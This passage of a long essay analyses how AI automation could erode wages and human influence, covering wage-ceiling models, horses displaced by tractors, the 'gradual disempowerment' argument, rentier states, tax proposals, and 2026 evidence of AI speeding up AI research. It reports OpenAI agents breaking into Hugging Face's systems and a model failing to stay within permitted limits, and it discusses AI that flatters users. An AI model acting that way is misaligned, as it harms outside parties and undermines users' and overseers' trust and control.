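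Wages then settle at or below the ceiling, which is the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person in the task that requires the most of it. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, so labour receives half of national income. If computers later supply 9,900 units, national income is 50 times as large and the labour share is 1%, though wages have not changed. As computing power keeps growing, the labour share approaches zero.

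The path to that outcome matters to individual workers. If computing power is scarce and therefore expensive, wages adjust gradually as companies automate one task after another. If computers are plentiful and automation is limited only by software, a trade can lose much of its pay suddenly, when software becomes available for its last task.

Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as good news for many workers, because most of what people do isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo writes more cautiously that much of today's work "may never be automated". Such jobs may not pay well either, and a waiter could keep his for life without ever getting a rise. In Restrepo's model, people keep supplementary work because their wages are too low to make replacing them worth the computing power.

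Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before computers could do any of their work. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages there. In an efficient economy this move cannot increase total output, so these workers must already be producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. The guarantee applies to total wages, not to each person's. It also fails if the zone needs land or energy that the rest of the economy can outbid it for. Horses, for example, had no land on which to set up a tractor-free farm.

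Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that this guarantee would reassure anyone working now. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose those gains. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers end up no worse off than they were without machines, but 85% worse off than they were at the peak.

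Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. They object that scarce materials such as rare earths might limit growth, and that some work is valuable only because a human does it. They give the example of athletes, who would be the human equivalent of racehorses. Demand for human performance would protect athletes, but it would support the rest of the workforce only if people spent far more of their income on watching others perform.

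They also question how quickly computing power can grow. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. These figures cover general-purpose chips and end before most of the recent spending on AI, so they are weak evidence of how many machines companies will buy. If progress is slow, though, machine time will stay expensive and the wage ceiling will stay high. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computers for decades at some visual tasks that computers can already do.

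### New work for horses and for people

The historical record is much more encouraging than either model's worst case. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) estimates that output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and that wages have risen with it, because machines and technology multiplied while workers stayed scarce. Tractors displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving American farms the labour of about 1.7 million workers a year. But tractors also created work, and by 1939 making them employed more people than making all other farm equipment.

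Horses once had a similar record. By 1900, a long series of inventions had failed to make them redundant. The locomotive, for example, was a substitute for coach horses but a complement to horses in general. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But trains carried so many more goods and passengers that more horses were needed to move them to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

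The railway created new work for horses because a locomotive could not leave the rails, but the motor lorry could go nearly anywhere a horse could. In a related argument about people, Korinek and Suh say that new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, describing it, reading the reply and judging whether it will do, all of which people could do long before chatbots existed. If they are right, new occupations have kept appearing because each machine could do only a few of the things people can do. The long record of new jobs, though good evidence about such machines, is then much weaker evidence about machines without that limitation.

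In 1915 a tractor company told farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for "the light jobs". This was fair at the time, because the company's tractors could not weed a field of maize, but by 1924 the Farmall tractor could do that work.

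## Institutions that no longer need people

Leontief expected the vote to save people from being displaced as horses were. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that governments would keep listening to voters once AI did the work. They describe how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to seize it. A shorter version of the paper appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

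### The argument

It consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly by supplying the labour and thought that these systems need in order to function.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people lose some of both kinds of control, and the results may drift away from what they want.
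4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

People control institutions explicitly by voting and shopping. They also have implicit control, which they don't have to exercise on purpose, because institutions need them. A government that wants a productive economy and a motivated army has to educate its population, whatever its leaders think of ordinary people. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because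 they have never lived without it.

The two kinds overlap more than the paper suggests. It lists strikes as explicit control, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Being needed is also not enough on its own, because people gain influence from their work when they can safely refuse to do it. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and gave them no say. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated because workers had too little bargaining power.

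### Why firms would replace people

Competition is the most obvious pressure. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile written for people choosing careers, describes a hypothetical company whose share price collapses after the board overrules its AI, because the AI had the better strategy. AI is also much easier to scale up. Training a thousand more experts would take years, but a company could copy a capable AI system as soon as it had the computing power.

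Kulveit and colleagues call another pressure "governance gaps". Employers have to pay people a minimum wage, keep their workplace safe and contribute to their social security, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Regulators may take years to catch up, and until they do, these rules make people more expensive to employ.

The last pressure can begin before the machines work well. If students and agencies expect AI to take over translation, fewer students will learn languages and agencies will spend less on training them. Ten years later there may be too few translators, so clients will use AI even for work it does badly. The shortage would partly correct itself by raising translators' pay and attracting new students, but those students would need teachers and years of study.

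### Relative and absolute losses

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of everything, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. In the earlier example of two machine owners, the second owner went through relative disempowerment as her share of the machines dwindled, then absolute disempowerment when her rival outbid her for land.

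The distinction between relative and absolute loss also applies to culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural loss to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now reach more people than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Absolute loss would mean a culture that people could no longer understand or that harmed them. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, which limits how much they can harm those followers. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit. In politics, people might keep voting while AI drafted the laws and advised ministers. That loss would be relative, but it would become absolute if the state no longer had to tolerate people.

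### A state funded by AI profits

An invented country shows how these losses could feed one another. At first, taxes on wages supply 60 of every 100 that its government spends, and taxes on AI companies supply 5. AI then takes over most work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

maximum = s / (1 + εs)

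Here, s is the labour share, and ε reflects how readily taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, but only 9% when it is 10%. The government therefore shifts to taxing AI profits, until they supply 80% of its revenue and wages supply 4%. It uses the money to pay every citizen a good income.

Nobody is poorer, but a strike by half the workforce would once have cost the government 30 and now costs it 2. A company with half the country's AI business could cost it 40 by moving abroad, so ministers have much more reason to listen to the company than to the strikers.

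The company also makes the assistants through which most people read the news. It pays for campaigns that present data centres as a source of national pride and the citizens' income as a waste of money. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing lawmakers and public attitudes in a similar way. The campaigns persuade voters, and parliament cuts both the tax and the citizens' income. Households now buy less, so other firms switch to supplying data centres. The company's share of the economy grows further, and so does its influence over ministers. AI surveillance may also let the police break up protests before they grow.

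Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of rescue as shifting the burden. The payments solve an economic problem by making everybody depend on the state just when it is losing its reasons to look after them. The voters' change of mind is the least convincing step in the example, because a majority has to accept a cut in its own income and nothing about the economics forces it to.

### Would people still own the machines?

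In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, a critic accepts that wages could disappear but not that people would lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, anyone can run more copies, and competition among the copies pushes their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Owners may have to stop supervising their AI systems to stay competitive, but they wouldn't have to give those systems their money.

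A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *gradual disempowerment*, similarly says that many shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, yet receive much of the profit.

This is a good reply for people who own a lot. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that the Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everybody has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Many people own hardly any shares, though everyone has a brain to work with. The Alignment Forum critic agrees that economic power would probably become very concentrated, and regards this as the real danger.

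Even large owners may not be safe. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a formal model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves too readily. If buyers cannot perfectly tell the mutants from the rest, prices stop directing machines to useful work. The mutants then take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero.

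The result goes further than Tugan-Baranovsky's loop of coal and iron, because here no owner has to prefer growth to consumption. But real owners would see their income shrinking, which would give them a strong reason to inspect their machines better or to ask the government to restrict copying.

### Would honest AI warn them?

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what its designers or users intend. The Alignment Forum critic argues that people with aligned AI could ask it what was likely to happen. If the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies learned this way that they were about to lose control, they would have strong reason to prevent it. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI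 is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The best reply comes from the same notes, where the critic tries to make the opposing case. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may find honest AI embarrassing because it would criticise their products. After some years, even the companies' staff might have no candid system to consult. One of the LessWrong commenters proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies foolish preferences won't make anybody wiser. The critic finds this kind of story coherent but doubts that honest AI would do so badly in the market, because people want accurate answers wherever they can check them.

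Ordinary people would also face companies and governments that have AI advisers of their own. Today someone who sues a large company may outwit its lawyers, because both sides rely on human brains. That person would have less chance if they had a cheap AI assistant and the company had a system running on a thousand times as much computing power. A warning is also of limited use to someone who can't act on it. The board in the 80,000 Hours example could know it was losing control and still lose money every time it tried to take control back.

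### Would voters put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, political movements and people changing their minds, so they describe a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. He points out that people also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they think it is about to fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause an upheaval long before AI could replace everyone. The LessWrong commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI.

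Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but he doesn't show that the public would win the resulting conflicts. That may depend on how much trouble the public could cause. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that shares just enough wealth to prevent a revolt. The paper cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution rose. It also gives the example of Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was competing with.

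Because such threats pass, a promise made under pressure is worth little afterwards. People therefore need concessions that are hard to withdraw, such as the vote or constitutional rights. If AI-run police made revolt hopeless, they would remove the reason for new concessions, and people would have to rely on the rights they had already won. It therefore matters a great deal whether they secure those rights while employers and armies still need people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both people's influence and any realistic way of getting it back.

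### Oil states

Some governments already live largely on money their citizens didn't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that a government with its own income can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "resource curse" hypothesis, that countries rich in natural resources tend to end up with less democracy and development. It also describes an "intelligence curse" hypothesis, which predicts something similar for automated economies.

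But oil states differ widely. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Saudi Arabia has given its citizens free health care and education but no national elections. Venezuela was a democracy for decades while it lived on oil, then became authoritarian and much poorer. Oil money therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people, and the institutions a country has when the money arrives seem to matter at least as much. The Saudi case suggests that citizens can keep an income without having much influence.

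None of these countries shows what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on what they earn. The Gulf monarchies employ millions of foreign workers, who have few rights even though these economies would stop without them. Oil states still need people to staff their hospitals and armies, so their record may make an automated state look safer than it would be.

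### Would losing influence be bad?

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. Like Millidge, he uses the aristocracy as an example, but for a different purpose. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The Alignment Forum critic similarly thinks that aligned AI might govern better than people, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

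The aristocrats, however, lost power to other people, and their children could become engineers or stand for election. People who lose influence to machines may have no similar way to regain it. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might one day choose to hand over control and be happy with the result. It worries that they might instead do so by accident, through a series of decisions that few would endorse as a whole.

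### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment. They first propose measuring it. One measure, labour's share of American GDP, shows no clear sign of disempowerment so far, since by their figures it has stayed around 60% for over a century. They would also track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create.

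Measuring how much institutions delegate to AI could give people time to act while they still have influence, but it would not preserve that influence by itself. The figures would be hard to interpret. For example, a board that approves every recommendation its AI makes would still count as a human decision-maker. Firms would have reason to hide how much they had delegated if the figures might lead to regulation. A country that saw a worrying trend might do nothing for fear of falling behind its rivals.

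### Steering research

Governments could instead encourage machines that make workers more useful. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people take away workers' bargaining power, while machines that extend people's abilities leave them able to insist on a share of the gains. Irwin and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology benefits workers broadly only if it raises what an additional worker contributes and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the increase.

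Taxes often encourage employers to replace workers with machines, because governments tend to tax work more heavily than machinery. Suppose a worker costs her employer $100 a day, of which $30 is tax, and an untaxed machine can do the same work for $80. The employer buys the machine, although the worker would cost only $70 without the tax. Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor have proposed taxing work and machinery more equally and paying for research into tools that help workers. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that governments should consider the effect on wages when they decide which innovations to support.

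Steering is the only one of these safeguards that could preserve income, influence and ability together, because people would keep doing work that others need. But it would get harder as machines got cheaper. If the price of the machine in the example falls to $60, equal taxes no longer save the job, and a firm or country that keeps the worker anyway has higher costs than its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on rules that require human oversight, with firms trying harder to get around them as they become more expensive to follow.

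People may not stay in charge even if they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models in practice, warns that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people on those teams let the AI make the judgements, and the teams still outperform everyone else, work could drift away from human values while people are still employed to do it.

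### Spreading ownership

Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in productive assets, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. They expect computers and robots to become the scarcest part of an automated economy, with nearly all its income going to their owners. If so, policies that don't share out that income would do little to reduce inequality.

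The Alignment Forum critic suggests a version meant to reduce people's dependence on the state. The government would give everybody money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then own their source of income and wouldn't need parliament to vote for it each year.

This would preserve income very well as long as the state respected property, but it would do nothing for ability. It would preserve less influence than one might expect. Like the second owner in the earlier example, a citizen who spent her whole return would always have the same number of machines and would lose ground to anyone who reinvested more. A country whose AI companies are foreign-owned would also have little to share out.

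Owning a few shares can't easily replace workers' power to strike, because a company keeps running when its small shareholders are unhappy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, but also discusses giving people economic leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold their labour.

### Taxing machines

A tax on machines can pay for a basic income or for public services, but it can easily miss most of the money the machines earn. Suppose a British warehouse earns £100 from its robots, pays £90 to a foreign company for the AI that runs them, and spends the other £10 on the robots themselves. The warehouse makes no profit, so corporation tax raises nothing, and a tax on robots reaches only the £10. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the United Kingdom and recommends a levy on AI revenue, or on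 licence fees as they leave the country. Competition among AI companies could lower the fee, which would help customers but leave the government with less to tax.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies often bill for. A 10% tax would add ten cents to each dollar of use. The companies that rent out the computing power would check the token counts. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so companies could not avoid the tax by moving profits to a tax haven. Users could still avoid it by running a model on their own computers, and the countries where the big AI companies are based might block the tax.

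The tax would preserve income and some public services, but it could make the government more dependent on AI companies, as in the invented country. It would also cover less of the economy as people became less important to it. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final use and exempt AI that one business sells to another. Alexander's steel and robot companies, which sell only to each other, would therefore never pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues intend it for a period when people are still the main consumers.

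## AI companies and their data centres in 2026

AI companies do something similar to Alexander's imaginary steel and robot companies when they use their models to build better models. Some of their computing power serves customers, and much of the rest goes into research that leads to a more capable model, which then helps with the next round of research. If the research kept growing and customers never got much out of it, the AI industry would be a real case of production as an end in itself.

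### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research its AI model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI does the work alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so the estimate could easily be too high.

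OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described in *Research acceleration* (2026) how much its researchers use agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, these agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, apparently because people now ask an agent.

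Hours are a poor measure of research, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI's evidence about results is more modest. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined one last worker who kept all the machinery going. Anthropic's remaining workers do this too, but the agents also depend on them for answers and approval.

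The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic let METR's staff study internal data for eleven weeks and interview about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this increase in speed to AI.

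The acceleration is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

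Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) covers an August risk report in which the company thought that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card, or technical document, accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company raised this to about 1.7 times in a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models.

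### Can the loop keep itself going?

AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power, so faster progress doesn't mean that AI could keep up the pace by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what it would take for AI progress to go on accelerating if those inputs stopped growing. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

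r × e × c > 1,

where r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of model capability, and c is the number of points gained per proportional improvement in algorithms. The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, so e has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. If e is 15%, one extra point leads to 15% more research, which makes algorithms 15% more efficient, and that is worth about one more point.

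Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough guess at the actual value of e. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI did not clearly help engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers thought that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 9%, each point of capability produces a little over half a point in the next round, then about a third, and the effect dies away. The researchers also think that the engineers exaggerated.

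But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the current value to be higher. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points, so these answers would put Anthropic over the threshold if the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. But the answers are poor evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) explains, METR gave little weight to quick polls on Slack, and one employee's higher output does not speed up the whole company equally.

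Several things could stop the loop even above the threshold. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and some improvements to algorithms work only on very large models. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

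Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while most other work changed slowly. This would be a software version of using coal and iron to produce more coal and iron. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. They don't expect the separation to be complete, since a system built to improve algorithms might discover a way of learning that is useful everywhere.

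### Who pays

So far, people outside the AI companies are buying a great deal of what those companies make. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports figures that Anthropic gave American regulators in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its workforce grew a little more than fivefold.

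How much the buyers benefit is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. They also cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots are worth far more to their users than AI companies earn from them. Both findings could be true, because national statistics barely count a chatbot's free answer to a question about a tax form or a rash.

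Anthropic interviewed 58 customers and found that firms mostly valued AI for letting them handle more work or give better service, and less for cutting costs (summarised in Japanese by HeadTopics, 2026). These firms had all chosen to pay for Claude, so they are probably happier with it than the average employer.

Anthropic's use of its own product has grown faster than its sales. By April 2026, this internal use was worth more, at the prices customers pay, than the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September, while revenue took nearly two years to grow 86-fold. This faster growth is the closest available sign of a rising reinvestment share in the AI industry. It is an imperfect sign because computing costs Anthropic less than it charges customers, and because internal use may have started from a small base and still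 be small compared with sales.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year, but the companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment. Kalecki asked why owners would keep investing in machines that only make machines. Investors in AI are betting that somebody will eventually pay for the results. If investors lose confidence, orders for chips and data centres could fall as quickly as orders for machinery do in Kalecki's example.

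Investment also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If spending grew at that rate from 1% of national income, it would reach 100% in less than four years. Computing power gets cheaper, so spending doesn't have to rise as fast as capacity, but the expansion would eventually slow down unless AI made the whole economy grow faster.

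Sales figures can exaggerate outside demand when suppliers finance their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker records $10 billion of sales and the AI company has a new data centre, although no member of the public has bought anything. Such deals are not necessarily suspicious. Car manufacturers lend money to car buyers, and this works because the buyers earn their wages elsewhere. The AI company likewise needs customers who don't depend on the chip maker's money. If its only large customer is another company that the chip maker finances, the three companies are close to Alexander's loop.

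### Electricity

Data centres also compete with households for electricity, which raises the fear that machines could outbid people for something people need. The supply of electricity can grow, unlike the supply of land, but building power stations and lines takes years.

A new data centre can make household electricity cheaper or more expensive. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and households use a billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then uses another billion. If the grid had spare capacity, the same cost is spread over twice as many kilowatt-hours, and the price falls to 5 cents. If the grid needs new power stations and lines that cost a further $150 million a year, and everyone pays the same rate, the price rises to 12.5 cents, and households pay a quarter more for the same service. A regulator could prevent this by charging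 the data centre for the whole $150 million, which would keep the households' price at 10 cents.

The data centre uses half of the electricity in all three cases, so we can learn very little about its effect on bills from its share of consumption. A better test would compare bills in places where data centres have opened with bills in similar places where they have not, before and after the opening. It would also have to account for other causes of rising bills, such as fuel prices and storm damage.

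Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Jedlička complained that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, and in these cases resistance worked, at least locally. But a developer can often build somewhere else, and residents of a poor town may be more willing to accept a data centre in return for the tax revenue.

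### What would prove the worry

As Luxemburg's reply to Tugan-Baranovsky showed, a high share of investment does not by itself prove that an industry is producing for its own sake. A railway under construction is all investment and carries no passengers yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments. Those experiments may still serve the released models, much as drug companies test many compounds for each one they sell.

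Better evidence would come from tracking where the output goes. One useful figure is the share of AI companies' sales that goes to customers outside the industry, excluding purchases that suppliers financed. Another is the share of all AI computing used to build more AI. If that share rose for ten years while outside use stagnated, it would be hard to keep describing the research as preparation for serving people. The evidence would be stronger still if investment continued after investors had stopped expecting customers to pay for it, for instance because governments wanted more powerful AI than their rivals had. Household bills are relevant too, because people can lose from the expansion even if they like the product.

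*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide research spending between computing and people, and how researchers spend their time. These figures would be good evidence of how far machines are displacing people inside AI companies, but much weaker evidence of what the research is for, since a laboratory with no human researchers could still be working on a malaria vaccine.

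By these tests, production in the AI industry is not yet an end in itself. Outside demand is large and growing fast, and investors still expect to profit from customers. But Anthropic's internal use of Claude has grown faster than its sales, which resembles the trend Tugan-Baranovsky described.

### Can competitors slow down?

An AI company that wanted to slow this loop would have to worry about its competitors. In the earlier example of two machine owners, the richer one could ignore her rival as long as she cared only about her own consumption. An AI company can't easily ignore its rivals, because customers and investors prefer whichever company has the best model. Each company might want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone.

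In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In June it published an essay, *When AI builds itself*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*, the essay called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide and to verify that everybody had complied. By this argument, a company that paused alone would mainly change who was in the lead. This is a reasonable view of the incentives, but it also gives every company an excuse to keep developing AI.

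Companies can nevertheless stop when their own systems cause trouble. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It shut down the service it used to train agents, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In September it reportedly shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its permitted limits in internal tests. Both decisions set OpenAI back while its competitors were free to continue. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to act, since no company wants its product to attack other firms. A company that merely thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has no comparable reason to stop.

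OpenAI also measured how restricting a single model affected its use of computing power. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and allowed work on it only in more secure facilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction may well have made work on Astra safer, but it hardly reduced the amount of training. Slowing the industry would therefore require limiting total computing power, or whatever else sets the pace, and not just one dangerous model.

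In September, several leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures on acceleration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

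The replies show how little the supporters had agreed on. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted a slower pace but argued, like Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, that companies could manage it themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended independent evaluators. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A government could solve the companies' problem by imposing the same limit on all of them, so Trump's refusal left them to rely on one another's promises. An American rule would still not have bound companies in other countries.

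Two months later, there was little sign of a slowdown at Anthropic. METR, whose study ended on 29 October, more than six weeks after Amodei's essay, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". It warned them that using AI to build AI could be a considerable safety risk, but expected its safety research to keep that risk manageable. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in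 a sample week in July. Anthropic considers this a low estimate, because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

Amodei may still have been sincere, since he had asked for everyone to slow down together. But an agreement would require companies to check on one another, and METR's report shows why this is difficult. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its competitors would probably need some of that information to be sure that Anthropic had slowed down. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', so that they could see the evidence without passing it on. Competitors would then have to trust the evaluators' conclusions, as the public now has to trust METR's.

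## Factory machine tools after 1945

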